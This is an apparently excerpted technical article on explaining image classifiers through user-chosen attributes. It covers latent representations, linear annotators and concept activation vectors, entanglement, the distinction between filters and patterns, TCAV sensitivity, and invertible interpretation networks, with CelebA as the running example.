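# Explaining classifiers in human attributes the user has chosen, by mapping latent representations to labelled properties

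## Why explain a classifier in attributes the user has chosen

A classifier is a program, today usually a neural network, that sorts inputs into a fixed set of classes. Attribute-based explanations describe why it assigned an input to a particular class, using properties a person can name, such as "smiling" or "blurry". The user chooses these properties, called attributes, and supplies examples labelled with them. Attribute-based methods then relate the labels to the numbers inside a network. Many papers call attributes "concepts".

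Vlassopoulos, van Erven and colleagues (2020), in *Explaining Predictions by Approximating the Local Decision Boundary*, trained a network to separate photographs of smiling women from all other photographs in a collection of celebrity faces. It classified 91.5% of the test photographs correctly. When the researchers averaged their explanations over 30 test photographs, they found that an open mouth and blur both influenced the network's decisions, even though blur has nothing to do with how the two classes are defined. A heat map, the most common kind of explanation for image classifiers, could not have revealed the effect of blur.

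### What a heat map leaves out

A heat map, or saliency map, colours the pixels of an image by how strongly they influenced the output. Blur has no location, so highlighting pixels cannot express it. Age and gender raise much the same difficulty. Liu, Luo and colleagues (2014), in *Deep Learning Face Attributes in the Wild*, looked at which parts of a picture their network used to recognise facial attributes. It used a small region for "Bags Under Eyes" or "Wearing Necklace", but a region spread across the face for "Young", "Male" and "Attractive". A heat map that highlights the face from forehead to chin is therefore as consistent with a decision based on age as with one based on gender. *Explaining in Style* (2021), a paper from Google, adds that heat maps also convey size and colour badly, and that they can show which areas one might change to alter the decision, but not how to change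 them.

Even a small, precisely placed highlight can be ambiguous. Mirhaji, Krishnaswamy and colleagues (2026) observe in *Vocabulary Aligned Explanations for Computer Vision Models* that one region can contain several attributes, and that the highlight does not show whether the presence or the absence of one of them mattered. In their example, an entomologist identifies a green metallic sweat bee partly by its green head and partly by its lack of a fuzzy body. It is unclear which pixels a highlight should mark to show that the fuzz is missing.

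*Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) showed saliency maps to 50 people and asked which of two concepts, the picture or its written caption, had mattered more to a network. They answered correctly 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. *Visual-TCAV* (2024) reports a similar test whose evaluator, apparently a language model, worked from written prompts. It identified the more important concept in 71.67% of cases from Grad-CAM saliency maps, 65.83% from Integrated Gradients saliency maps and 98.33% from a concept-based explanation. Such a test is easier with an explanation that already refers to the concepts, which is largely the reason to use one.

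### Latent vectors and the networks that produce them

These methods first turn pixels into a list of numbers, then map that list to attributes. The encoder is the part of a network that produces the list, which is called the input's latent representation, or latent vector. The latent space is the set of all possible latent vectors. In *SEMASIA*, Pandolfo, Grimaldi and colleagues (2026) collected latent vectors from 1,697 vision models by recording the activity of the last layer before the part that computes the class. In one of these models, the vector has 2,048 entries. Pictures with similar content tend to lie close together in the latent space, but the individual entries usually have no name.

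A decoder turns a latent vector back into an image. A variational autoencoder (VAE) consists of an encoder and a decoder trained together to reproduce an image from a latent vector much shorter than the image. Training also pushes the latent vectors of the whole dataset towards a standard Gaussian distribution, a bell curve in every dimension. Vlassopoulos and colleagues rely on this when they use the straight-line distance between two latent vectors to measure how much two images differ. The same distance between raw pixels is a poor measure, because shifting an object slightly or changing the lighting alters thousands of pixels without changing anything a viewer cares about.

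A generative adversarial network (GAN) trains a generator, which makes images from latent vectors, against a discriminator, which learns to tell those images from real ones. Ghandeharioun, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *DISSECT*, prefer GANs for explanation because GAN images tend to be high quality, while VAE images are often blurry. But a plain GAN has no encoder, so using one to explain a given photograph requires adding an encoder.

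The latent space can belong to the classifier itself or to a separate network. Vlassopoulos and colleagues train a separate VAE, which lets them explain a classifier without access to its internals. However, the classifier may label a photograph and its reconstruction differently. They call agreement between the two labels label stability. It held for 91% of the CelebA photographs, and they explained only those. Their method also runs the classifier on decoded images, so the sensitivity to blur may partly reflect the softness of the VAE's images rather than how the classifier treats ordinary photographs.

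A network that learns only to reconstruct images may also group them less clearly by class. Pandolfo and colleagues trained a classifier and a plain autoencoder with the same encoder design on three small image datasets. The classifier's latent vectors formed compact clusters by class, while the autoencoder's did so only modestly for handwritten digits and clothing, and hardly at all for natural images. They judged the clustering from plots, and a plain autoencoder lacks a VAE's pressure toward a Gaussian latent distribution, so the result suggests a possible problem for VAE-based methods but doesn't establish one.

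### CelebA

The face photographs in the opening example come from CelebA, which Liu and colleagues released with their paper on predicting facial attributes. MMLAB, the Hong Kong laboratory that maintains the dataset, reports on its official page, *Large-scale CelebFaces Attributes (CelebA) Dataset*, that it contains 202,599 images of 10,177 people. A professional labelling company labelled each image with 40 yes-or-no attributes and the positions of five facial landmarks, producing more than eight million attribute labels in total.

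Labellers can check some of the attributes by looking, such as "Eyeglasses", "Wearing Hat", "Bald" and "Bangs". Others call for an opinion, such as "Attractive", "Young", "Big Nose" and "Chubby". "Blurry" describes the photograph rather than the person. The network of Liu and colleagues predicted eyeglasses and hats with 99% accuracy, but "Oval Face" with only 66% and "Big Lips" with 68%. Its average over all 40 attributes was 87%. Vague attributes probably account for part of that spread. Accuracy is only a rough guide, though, because a predictor can score well on a rare attribute by nearly always outputting "no". Human labelling on this scale also leaves mistakes, which carry over to any function that learns from the labels.

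CelebA became the usual test bed for several practical reasons. Liu and colleagues described it as 20 times larger than the largest public dataset of its kind at the time, and it is free for non-commercial research. More important for explanation, every photograph has all 40 labels. A researcher can define a class from two of them, as Vlassopoulos and colleagues did with "Smiling" and "Male", train a classifier on it, and then check whether an explanation identifies those two attributes. Ghandeharioun and colleagues value the dataset because its attributes are nuanced and depend on one another, as attributes do outside the laboratory. CelebA is still in use, and is the only one of the eight image collections in *SEMASIA* with several independent labels per image.

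That dependence between attributes also has a drawback. Liu and colleagues found that "Attractive" and "Heavy Makeup" are strongly related in their network, so a method that tries to change one may well change the other, which is called entanglement. They also mention that the pictures are of celebrities and were taken by professional photographers, so findings on CelebA, including those about blur, may not carry over to phone snapshots.

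### From image to explanation in three links

Vlassopoulos and colleagues connect a photograph with an explanation through a chain that, with variations, also underlies other methods that begin from chosen attributes:

input *x* → latent vector *z* → attribute scores *a* → explanation

The user needs only unlabelled images to learn the step from input to latent vector. The encoder learns from these images, as does a decoder if the method has to turn altered latent vectors back into images. If the method reads the latent vector from a layer of the classifier, the encoder already exists and needs no further training.

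The user's choices enter between latent vector and attribute scores. The user decides on a list of *p* attributes and supplies examples marked yes or no for each, taken from the classifier's training data or from elsewhere. From the examples for attribute *j* the method learns an annotator *a<sub>j</sub>*, a function that takes a latent vector and returns a number between 0 and 1, the estimated probability that the attribute is present. An image then becomes a short vector

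*a* = (*a*<sub>1</sub>(*z*), …, *a<sub>p</sub>*(*z*)).

The CelebA experiment used nine attributes (*p* = 9), including "Male", "Smile", "Young", "Open Mouth" and "Blurry". The annotators were trained on 9,000 of the roughly 162,000 training photographs. Information that the nine scores don't capture remains in the latent vector as a residual, and the classifier may well depend on it.

To turn scores into an explanation, the user supplies the photograph in question, and the classifier supplies the answers. The method generates many variants, records how the classifier labels each, and fits a simple surrogate model to those labels. In the simplest case the surrogate is a weighted sum,

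*g*(*a*) = *β*<sub>0</sub> + *β*<sub>1</sub>*a*<sub>1</sub> + … + *β<sub>p</sub>a<sub>p</sub>*,

and the weights are the explanation: a large positive *β* for "Smile" means that more of a smile moves the decision towards the first class. Vlassopoulos and colleagues take their variants from around the nearest point at which the classifier changes its mind.

The annotators learn what people mean by a word, and the surrogate learns what the classifier does. Errors in either can make an explanation wrong. In an example from Vlassopoulos and colleagues, a user labels a dataset in which all the men have short hair and all the women have long hair. The annotator for "Male" will then respond to hair length as well as gender. A similar problem could explain the finding about open mouths. Many people open their mouths when they smile, so an annotator for "Open Mouth" may partly detect smiling, which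 the classifier was supposed to use. The surrogate can describe the classifier well only if the chosen attributes are rich enough to reproduce the classifier's decisions near the image.

Mirhaji and colleagues have experts write logical rules for each class in advance, instead of fitting a surrogate at the end. Their system then selects the rule that best agrees with the predicted attributes and the classifier's label. This gives the user an explanation in the field's own terms, such as the green head and the missing fuzz. They state that such a rule interprets the evidence by the standards of the field and does not reconstruct how the classifier reached its decision.

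### Why the user should choose

Users should choose the attributes because different readers need different explanations. Vlassopoulos and colleagues argue that a developer fixing classification errors should not receive the same output as an authority checking compliance with fairness rules. For the smiling-women classifier, the developer might ask about blur, lighting and open mouths, because those suggest which photographs to add to the training data. The authority would ask about age, gender and skin tone, and would have little use for information about blur. Features that software extracts automatically, such as patches of similar pixels, are sometimes enough for a developer. For most other readers, someone has to make the effort to collect labels for the concepts those readers use.

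Later work supports the premise that audiences differ in what they need from an explanation. *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (2025) finds that developers use explanations to debug models and improve training data, whereas regulators and auditors may demand evidence that a system meets legal and ethical standards. The paper does not establish that a list of attributes gives an auditor what the law requires.

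One objection is that people can only choose attributes they have thought of. Ghandeharioun and colleagues illustrate this problem with a classifier for melanoma, a skin cancer. It might respond to a lesion's size and jagged border, as it should, but also to the ink marks that surgeons draw on the skin. An explanation in terms of size, border and colour would look sensible but omit the ink marks.

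### Discovering factors first and naming them afterwards

StylEx, the system in *Explaining in Style*, reverses the order by finding attributes first and having people name them afterwards. It trains a GAN with an added encoder. During training, the generator receives the classifier's output as an extra input and is penalised whenever the classifier responds differently to a photograph and its reconstruction. A search procedure, AttFind, then tests the coordinates that control the generator's style. It takes images that the classifier places outside some class, say "young", shifts each coordinate up and down, and measures how much the score for "young" rises on average. It keeps the coordinate with the largest effect, sets aside the images for which that coordinate alone makes a large difference, and repeats the search on the rest. People then look at the altered images and describe what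 they see changing.

When the researchers asked participants to describe each change in one to four words, all of them used "glasses" for the top coordinate of a classifier of perceived age. For every coordinate but one, all the descriptions had at least one word in common. The naming test covered only faces, cats and dogs, which the researchers picked because lay people know them well, so it provides little evidence about whether people could name what changes in a retinal scan.

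The coordinates also influenced the classifiers' decisions. Changing up to ten of them reversed the decision for 93.9% of images with the perceived-age classifier and 100% with a classifier of retinal disease, but only 25% with cats and dogs. Including the classifier in the training made almost no difference for faces, but without it the generator for retinal images produced only healthy-looking eyes, and no decision changed. This order is most useful for medical images, because often nobody knows the relevant attributes in advance or has labelled them.

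*DISSECT* discovers several factors at once. Its generator has a fixed number of "knobs", each meant to change the classifier's output. A second network is trained to predict which knob caused a change by comparing the image before and after, and the generator's training loss rises if two knobs produce similar changes. The method uses the classifier's probabilities and gradients instead of human labels. Ghandeharioun and colleagues say that this spares users the work of defining attributes and can reveal attributes they would have missed, such as the surgical ink. They acknowledge that separating factors without labels is particularly hard.

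A discovered factor may track the classifier closely and still be hard to describe. Akash, Bhusal and colleagues (2026), in *Naming the Concepts Classifiers Rely On*, object that a person has to label each factor afterwards and that nothing guarantees a consistent meaning, since the same factor can highlight the body of a guitar in one picture and the fretboard in the next. This objection applies more to the methods they tested, which break a classifier's activations into parts, than to StylEx, whose participants mostly agreed on what they saw. Their own method fixes the names first and fits them to the classifier's activations. On ImageNet, a large collection of everyday images, it scored lower than the best method with unnamed factors (0.902 against 0.939) in a test of how much removing the top-ranked concepts hurts predictions, but higher (0.973 against 0.952) in the reverse test, which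 adds concepts back.

An auditor who asks whether gender affects a classifier also needs an answer when it doesn't. StylEx returns the coordinates with the largest effects. If none of the top ten looks like gender, the classifier may ignore gender, gender may rank eleventh, or its effect may be spread over several coordinates that people named something else. If the user puts "Male" on the list from the start, the explanation gives it a weight, even if that weight is close to zero. The auditor's remaining concern is whether the annotator learned gender or something correlated with it, such as hair length.

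## Predicting attributes from a latent vector with linear models

An annotator for "Male" can pick up hair length from its training labels, but its predictions also depend on how it turns a latent vector into a score. The simplest annotators are linear, meaning they multiply each latent coordinate by a weight and add up the results. The weights also define a direction in latent space, and moving a latent vector along it may make a face smile more or look older. Explanation methods use such changes to probe a classifier, but weights that predict an attribute well can work poorly for changing it.

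### From labelled images to an annotator

Vlassopoulos and colleagues start by passing the labelled images through the encoder of their VAE. This gives one latent vector *z<sub>i</sub>* per image, with 100 entries for CelebA. Each vector keeps its image's label, *y<sub>i</sub>* = +1 if the attribute is present and −1 if it is absent. They then fit a logistic regression,

*a*(*z*) = sigmoid(*θ*·*z* + *b*), where sigmoid(*s*) = 1/(1 + *e*<sup>−*s*</sup>).

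Here *θ* is a list of 100 weights, *θ*·*z* is the weighted sum of the latent coordinates, and *b* is a constant. The sigmoid squeezes the sum into a probability between 0 and 1. Fitting means choosing the *θ* and *b* that minimise

Σ<sub>*i*</sub> log(1 + exp(−*y<sub>i</sub>*(*θ*·*z<sub>i</sub>* + *b*))) + *λ*‖*θ*‖².

The first term grows when the annotator assigns a high probability to the wrong label. The second term penalises large weights, and the user sets its strength, *λ*. Without the penalty, an attribute that a flat plane separates perfectly would have no best solution, because scaling up the weights would always reduce the first term further. The penalty also makes the annotator less likely to fit chance patterns in the labelled sample.

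The last step is to treat *θ* as the attribute direction. The gradient of *a*(*z*) is *a*(1 − *a*)*θ*, so among all small steps of a given length, the one along *θ* raises the predicted probability most. Suppose *θ* has length 2 and the predicted probability starts at 0.5. One unit step along *θ* raises it to 0.88, and a second raises it to 0.98. Further steps barely change the probability, but each still raises the raw score *θ*·*z* + *b* by 2, so raw scores are easier to use when comparing directions.

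Each CelebA annotator has only 101 parameters, which is why 9,000 labelled images were enough. To check the result, Vlassopoulos and colleagues added and subtracted a unit step along each direction and inspected the decoded images. They judged that the attributes approximately matched the intended concepts. They give no accuracy figures for the annotators, so the evidence that "Open Mouth" corresponds to an open mouth comes from these images.

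Whether a linear annotator works depends on the encoder's training. Vlassopoulos and colleagues first added a term to the VAE's training that favoured preserving the classifier's probabilities. This made the latent space less linear, so they dropped the term, trained the VAE in the usual way, and kept the checkpoint that best preserved the probabilities.

### Mean differences and separating planes

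A simpler recipe needs no fitting. It averages the latent vectors of the images with the attribute, averages those of the images without it, and subtracts:

*v* = mean(*z* with attribute) − mean(*z* without attribute).

There is no penalty to tune, but the difference contains everything that separates the two groups on average. If nearly all the bearded faces belong to men, the "beard" vector also contains whatever else distinguishes men's photographs from women's.

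Another approach is to find a plane that separates the two groups and use its normal, the vector perpendicular to the plane, as the direction. Shen, Gu and colleagues (2019), in *Interpreting the Latent Space of GANs for Semantic Face Editing*, did this for face-generating GANs with a method called InterFaceGAN. They generated 500,000 faces from random 512-entry latent vectors and scored each face with a network trained on CelebA's labels. For each of five attributes, they kept only the 10,000 highest-scoring and 10,000 lowest-scoring faces, because the scoring network was unreliable on ambiguous faces, such as middle-aged ones. They then trained a linear support vector machine, which finds the separating plane with the widest margin, on 70% of these.

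The planes classified at least 95.6% of the held-out clear cases correctly. On the remaining 480,000 faces, accuracy ranged from 75.3% for age to 90.3% for pose. The scoring network's own mistakes account for part of the drop. But explanations near a decision boundary often involve borderline cases, such as a slight smile, and these figures are less informative about those. The human labels also influence the direction only indirectly, through the network that scored the faces.

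Shen and colleagues edited a face by replacing *z* with *z* + *αn*, where *n* is the normal scaled to length 1. Small moves changed the intended attribute, but faces moved more than about five units from the plane no longer looked like the same person. The method also worked for image quality, which is a property of the picture rather than the person. They labelled 4,000 badly generated faces by hand, found a "quality" direction, and repaired visible flaws by moving along it. A linear direction for "Blurry" is therefore at least plausible.

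Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues apply the same method inside the classifier being explained. They record one layer's activations for images with and without a concept, fit a linear classifier to separate the two sets, and call its weight vector a concept activation vector (CAV). This requires access to the classifier's internals but no decoder, since altered vectors don't have to be turned back into images. The user must also choose a layer. Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022) note in *Navigating Neural Space* that networks tend to represent colours and edges in early layers and more abstract concepts closer to the output.

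All these recipes start from labelled images, whereas some later methods derive a direction from a text description.

### When one direction carries another attribute

Take a latent space with two coordinates, and suppose the annotators have the directions

*θ*<sub>beard</sub> = (0.8, 0.6) and *θ*<sub>male</sub> = (0, 1).

Both vectors have length 1. A unit step along *θ*<sub>beard</sub> raises the "beard" score by 0.8² + 0.6² = 1 and the "male" score by 0.8 × 0 + 0.6 × 1 = 0.6. The two attributes are entangled, so if the step changes a classifier's output, the change may be due to either one.

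The usual remedy is projection, which subtracts the shared part:

*θ*<sub>beard</sub> − (*θ*<sub>beard</sub>·*θ*<sub>male</sub>)*θ*<sub>male</sub> = (0.8, 0.6) − 0.6 × (0, 1) = (0.8, 0).

A move of (0.8, 0) raises "beard" by 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 and leaves "male" unchanged. To hold several attributes fixed, the method subtracts the part of the target attribute's direction that lies in the span of their directions.

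For directions of length 1, the product *θ*<sub>beard</sub>·*θ*<sub>male</sub> is the cosine of the angle between them. Shen and colleagues found cosines of 0.49 between age and gender (with "male" as the positive end), 0.38 between age and eyeglasses, and 0.52 between gender and eyeglasses. Across the generated faces, the scores for the same pairs had correlations of 0.42, 0.35 and 0.47. Similar values are expected, because the correlation between two scores equals the cosine between their directions if the latent vectors follow a standard Gaussian distribution and the scores are linear. Much of the entanglement therefore comes from the data. Older men in the training photographs wear glasses more often, and the generator learned this association.

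In *InterFaceGAN*, a longer version of the work, Shen, Yang and colleagues (2020) measured how moving along a direction changes the image. They edited 2,000 faces and scored them again. Moving along the age direction raised the age score by 0.50, the male score by 0.35 and the eyeglasses score by 0.08. Moving along the eyeglasses direction raised the male score by 0.37, more than it raised the eyeglasses score (0.24) or the age score (0.19). The cosine between two directions is the same whichever one is edited, but these side effects are not, so the cosine gives only a rough idea of how an edit will change the image.

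In the researchers' examples, faces that had turned male as they aged kept their gender once the gender direction was subtracted. But when two attributes go together, subtraction also weakens the intended change. If the cosine between their directions is *c*, a unit step along the projected direction raises the wanted score by √(1 − *c*²), which is 0.8 at *c* = 0.6 and 0.31 at *c* = 0.95. At 0.95, the same change therefore takes a step more than three times as long, and long steps stop a face looking like the same person.

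The projected step also leads to combinations that are rare in the data, such as bearded women. The decoder and the classifier were both trained on few such images. If the classifier's decision changes on one of them, the cause may be the beard or the unusualness of the image.

Projection also changes what the direction describes. The original direction describes how bearded faces typically differ from clean-shaven ones, including that they are mostly men's. It suits an auditor who wants to know how a classifier's decisions differ between the bearded and clean-shaven people it will meet. The projected direction describes the effect of a beard when the "male" score is held constant, so it suits an auditor who wants to know whether the classifier treats bearded men differently from clean-shaven men. Projection removes only the attributes someone has listed, so hair length remains in the direction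 if nobody labelled it.

A cosine of zero does not guarantee separation either. StyleGAN, one of the generators that Shen and colleagues studied, first maps its Gaussian latent vector into a second space, W, which has no prescribed distribution. The attribute directions in W were almost perpendicular, yet making a face older could still give it glasses. Subtracting the eyeglasses component from the age direction would have changed little, because that component was already close to zero. Shen and colleagues suggest that linear boundaries may be inaccurate in W and that a nonlinear classifier might do better. Nonlinear maps between latent vectors and attributes are one response to such failures.

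### Why the best predictor need not be the direction of change

Suppose that *a* is the strength of an attribute and *d* is the lighting, that the two vary independently, and that the encoder stores them as

*z*<sub>1</sub> = *a* + *d* and *z*<sub>2</sub> = *d*.

A linear model can predict *a* exactly with weights (1, −1), because *z*<sub>1</sub> − *z*<sub>2</sub> = *a*. But when the attribute increases by one unit and the lighting stays the same, *z* changes by (1, 0). Adding (1, −1) to *z* instead raises *a* by 2 and lowers *d* by 1. The face gains the attribute, but the picture also gets darker, so any change in the classifier's output might be due to the darkness.

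Stefan Haufe and colleagues drew this distinction in 2014 for linear models of brain recordings, and Pahde and colleagues applied it to CAVs. They call the predictive weights a filter and the direction of change a pattern. The two can point in different directions because a filter has to cancel out distractors, meaning anything in the latent vector unrelated to the label. Differences in scale between coordinates also change the filter's direction. If the attribute shows up in a coordinate whose values are a thousand times larger than the others, logistic regression gives that coordinate a correspondingly small weight, even though the attribute changes it most.

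The two are linked by a short formula. Write *Σ* for the covariance matrix of the latent coordinates, which holds the variance of each coordinate and the covariance of each pair. Ordinary linear regression of the label *t* on *z* gives the weights *θ* = *Σ*<sup>−1</sup>cov(*z*, *t*). The pattern is *p* = cov(*z*, *t*)/var(*t*). It follows that

*p* is proportional to *Σθ*.

In the lighting example, if *a* and *d* both have variance 1, then *Σ* has rows (2, 1) and (1, 1), and multiplying it by (1, −1) gives (1, 0), as expected. For a yes-or-no label, Pahde and colleagues show that the pattern reduces to the difference between the two group means. Taking this difference therefore estimates the direction of change, while logistic regression and the separating plane estimate predictive weights.

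Pahde and colleagues tested this on images for which they knew the right answer. They printed timestamps onto 1% of the melanoma photographs in a skin-lesion dataset, brightened 20% of the hand X-rays in one age class, and generated cartoon birds from interchangeable parts. This gave them pairs of images with and without the concept, and they took the difference in a network's activity within each pair as the true direction. In all 13 convolutional layers of the network they examined most closely, the pattern was closer to the true direction than the support vector machine's weights were, while the weights were better at distinguishing images with the concept from those without it. Rescaling the features brought the weights closer to the true direction, but the pattern was still closer. They therefore recommend predictive weights for deciding whether a concept is present, and patterns for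 changing it or measuring sensitivity to it.

However, the mean difference removes only distractors that vary independently of the label. If lighting and the attribute have correlation *r*, the pattern in the example becomes (1 + *r*, *r*), and moving along this pattern changes the lighting by *r* for each unit of the attribute. The predictive weights remain (1, −1), because subtraction still recovers *a* exactly. CelebA's attributes are often correlated, so switching from logistic weights to mean differences can replace one kind of contamination with another. Pahde and colleagues leave separating correlated concepts to future work.

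The original objection is weaker for VAEs. If the latent coordinates are uncorrelated and have equal variance, *Σ* is a multiple of the identity matrix, and *Σθ* points the same way as *θ*. For logistic regression, the agreement is exact if the two groups are Gaussian with the same covariance, and otherwise approximate. A VAE's training pushes the latent vectors towards a standard Gaussian, which has these properties. In the lighting example, this training would discourage the original coordinates, whose correlation is 0.71, and favour something like *z* = (*a*, *d*), for which the weights and the direction are both (1, 0). The random vectors fed to a GAN are standard Gaussian by construction.

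The reply is sound, but the push is only one part of a VAE's training, so a user should compute *Σ* from the actual latent vectors before relying on it. It also doesn't cover CAVs, because ordinary classifier training has no such term. Pandolfo and colleagues found that larger vision models use more directions of their latent space than smaller models of the same family, but spread the variance less evenly among them. Uneven variance is one cause of the difference between the weights and the direction, so the difference may be larger in large classifiers. A user can rotate and rescale the coordinates until they are uncorrelated and have equal variance, which is called whitening. Converting the weights found in those coordinates back into a step in the original space gives the pattern.

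Neither a VAE nor whitening removes entanglement. If beards and maleness correlate in the data, their directions overlap by about the same amount, even in a perfectly Gaussian latent space.

### How much a linear annotator can read

*CLIP is All You Need for Human-like Semantic Representations in Stable Diffusion* (Braunstein, Toneva and Ilg, November 2025) tests linear readout on a much broader set of attributes than the five facial ones. Stable Diffusion generates pictures from text. A separately trained network, CLIP, encodes the prompt, and a diffusion network then turns random noise into a latent image over 50 rounds. The researchers used 1,000 nouns as one-word prompts. People had rated each noun from 1 to 5 on 229 attributes, such as whether the thing is dangerous or lightweight. At every stage, the researchers predicted each rating with a ridge regression, a linear model with the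 same penalty on large weights but no sigmoid.

On the final latent image, 99.74% of these models predicted the ratings of unseen nouns significantly better than chance. A model can beat chance and still be far off, so the average errors are more informative. They were lowest at the last layer of CLIP and higher throughout the diffusion process. Braunstein and colleagues conclude that CLIP provides the meaning and the diffusion network mostly turns it into an image. To their surprise, physical attributes such as "does it have corners?" were harder to predict than others such as "do you love it?".

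Linear models could not reliably predict a few attributes, even from CLIP's output. For "Is it a person?", "does it have feathers?" and "is it a specific gender?", nearly all nouns share the same rating, so a linear model has little to learn from. Rare CelebA attributes pose the same problem. Ratings for "Is it dense?" vary more, but the models still failed to predict them reliably, perhaps because density is a ratio of weight to size.

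The ratings describe nouns rather than individual images, so every generated bear has the same scores, whatever it looks like. A model predicting them from the latent image therefore has to recover what people think of bears in general. CLIP has an obvious advantage here because its input is the word "bear". Braunstein and colleagues say that no suitable set of images with attribute ratings exists yet and that they plan to create one. For now, their result is better evidence that linear models can recover general knowledge about objects than that they can recover what a particular image shows.

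They also compared entanglement in the models with entanglement in the ratings, using the cosine between the weights for two attributes. In CLIP, 31.5% of attribute pairs were entangled for the raters but not in the weights, and 3.7% were entangled in the weights but not for the raters. In the diffusion network's output, the figures were 4.0% and 20.2%. They interpret this as evidence that CLIP separates attributes better than the later stages do. Because they whitened the vectors before fitting, the difference between weights and direction of change is not a problem here.

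Some of CLIP's apparent advantage could come from a stricter threshold in the significance test, which checks whether a cosine is larger than shuffled weights would produce. The threshold is higher when a model has fewer weights. The CLIP models had about 120 weights, and the models for the diffusion output had at least 1,550. At the 5% level, a cosine must therefore exceed roughly 0.15 for CLIP but only 0.04 for the diffusion output.

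Pandolfo and colleagues used linear models to predict labels from the latent vectors of images in four collections, comparing pairs of networks that differed in one respect. Larger networks gave clearly better predictions than smaller ones of the same family. Training on varied copies of the images, such as cropped or recoloured ones, also helped, but pretraining on a larger version of ImageNet lowered the scores. The labels were classes, such as digits or species of flower, so the findings make it likely, but don't show, that facial attributes are easier to predict from larger networks.

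### An attribute can be readable without being used

If an annotator predicts an attribute accurately, the latent vector contains information about that attribute, but the classifier may not use it. This is clearest when the latent space belongs to a separate VAE, which has to encode hats and backgrounds in order to reconstruct them. The classifier's own layers can also contain information that doesn't affect its output.

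Testing with CAVs (TCAV), the method for which Kim and colleagues introduced concept activation vectors, measures use by taking a derivative. Let *f*(*z*) be the score that the rest of the classifier computes for a class from the layer's activity *z*, and let *v* be the concept's direction. The sensitivity for one image is

*S* = ∇*f*(*z*)·*v*,

which is the rate at which the class score changes as *z* moves along *v*. If the gradient is (0.3, −0.1) and *v* is (1, 0), then *S* = 0.3, and a small step of 0.1 raises the score by about 0.03. The TCAV score, in the form Pahde and colleagues use, is the fraction of images containing the concept for which *S* is positive. They read a score near 0.5 as little or no influence, higher scores as a positive influence and lower ones as a negative influence.

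Pahde and colleagues built a small example in which an annotator can read a concept that the classifier doesn't use. The classifier's gradient is (1, −1) everywhere and the concept lies along (1, 1), so the sensitivity is 1 − 1 = 0. The pattern gave the correct sensitivity of zero, but the support vector machine's weights gave a positive or negative one depending on the angle of an unrelated distractor. Because the TCAV score counts only signs, a slight error in the estimated direction can change it greatly. If the estimated direction is (1, 0.9), the sensitivity is 0.1 for every image, and the score becomes 1.

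They also tested the opposite case with the cartoon birds. One part defined each of ten species and the other parts varied at random, so an accurate classifier had to use the defining part. With two of three network designs, patterns gave scores as far from 0.5 as possible, while predictive weights understated the dependence. With the third design, every method scored perfectly. But the measure ignores sign, so a method that consistently reported the wrong sign would also have scored perfectly.

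Entanglement can make a classifier appear to use an attribute that it ignores, even when the attribute's direction of change is right. Suppose a classifier responds only to smiling, with its gradient along the "Smile" direction, and "Open Mouth" has a cosine of 0.5 with that direction. The classifier will appear half as sensitive to open mouths as to smiles, although it doesn't use the mouth itself. Projecting "Smile" out of "Open Mouth" reduces this sensitivity to zero. If another classifier remained sensitive after the projection, that would be better evidence that it uses the mouth itself.

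A more demanding test is to train the classifier to stop using the direction and see whether its behaviour changes. Pahde and colleagues did this by adding the penalty *S*² during further training of the skin-lesion classifiers. In the network VGG16, the share of a heat map's total relevance that fell on the printed timestamp dropped from 0.62 to 0.26 when they used the pattern, but only to between 0.54 and 0.60 when they used the predictive weights. Accuracy on clean images fell from 0.82 to 0.80. In another network, ResNet18, the pattern raised accuracy on images that all carried a timestamp from 0.54 to 0.73, while the best predictive weights raised it to 0.60. But accuracy on clean images fell from 0.84 to 0.76, which suggests that the penalty also suppressed something the classifier needed.

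## Translating latent vectors with an invertible network

Editing with an attribute direction moves every latent vector by the same step. This works poorly if adding glasses changes the vector differently for young and old faces. Esser, Rombach and Ommer (2020), in *A Disentangling Invertible Interpretation Network for Explaining Latent Representations*, replace the direction with a second neural network, *T*, which rewrites the whole latent vector as a list of blocks. Each attribute the user has chosen gets its own block, and a residual block holds everything else. *T* has an exact inverse, so a user can change one block, convert the result back into an ordinary latent vector and run the rest of the original network on it.

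### From latent vector to blocks and back

Esser and colleagues cut the network they want to explain at one layer. The part before the cut, *E*, computes the latent vector *z* from an image, and the part after it, *G*, computes the output from *z*. The interpretation network then computes

*T*(*z*) = (*z̃*<sub>0</sub>, *z̃*<sub>1</sub>, …, *z̃<sub>K</sub>*),

where *z̃*<sub>1</sub> to *z̃<sub>K</sub>* are the blocks for *K* attributes and *z̃*<sub>0</sub> is the residual. Together the blocks have exactly as many entries as *z*. To test an attribute, the user replaces its block, applies *T*<sup>−1</sup> to get an edited vector *z*\*, and computes *G*(*z*\*).

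An annotator has no such inverse. Many latent vectors have a "Smile" score of 0.9, so the score alone doesn't determine which one to feed back into the network. With *T*, the new "Smile" block and the old values of all the other blocks determine exactly one vector. If the user changes nothing, the inverse returns the original *z* and the output stays the same. When *z* comes from the classifier's own layer, the method also needs no decoder, and the problem of label stability disappears. But there may be no real photograph that would produce the edited vector.

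Most neural networks have no inverse, so Esser and colleagues build *T* from coupling layers, which they can undo by simple arithmetic. A coupling layer splits its input into halves *h*<sub>1</sub> and *h*<sub>2</sub> and computes

*h̃*<sub>1</sub> = *h*<sub>1</sub> · *s*<sub>1</sub>(*h*<sub>2</sub>) + *t*<sub>1</sub>(*h*<sub>2</sub>)

*h̃*<sub>2</sub> = *h*<sub>2</sub> · *s*<sub>2</sub>(*h̃*<sub>1</sub>) + *t*<sub>2</sub>(*h̃*<sub>1</sub>).

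The functions *s* and *t* are small neural networks that output a scale and a shift for each entry. Suppose *h*<sub>1</sub> = 3, and the networks compute a scale of 4 and a shift of 1 from *h*<sub>2</sub>. Then *h̃*<sub>1</sub> = 13. Given *h*<sub>2</sub>, we can compute the same scale and shift again and recover (13 − 1)/4 = 3. The inverse first recovers *h*<sub>2</sub> from *h̃*<sub>1</sub> and *h̃*<sub>2</sub>, and then *h*<sub>1</sub>. The small networks never have to run backwards, so they can be as complicated as the designer likes, provided no scale is zero. *T* also rescales the entries and shuffles their order between coupling layers so that all of them can interact. Esser and colleagues used 12 such rounds for latent vectors with 64 or 256 entries, and six for vectors with 2,048.

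### Training on pairs that share an attribute

The user defines an attribute with pairs of images that share it. For animal species, each pair shows two animals of the same species, which may differ in pose, colour and background.

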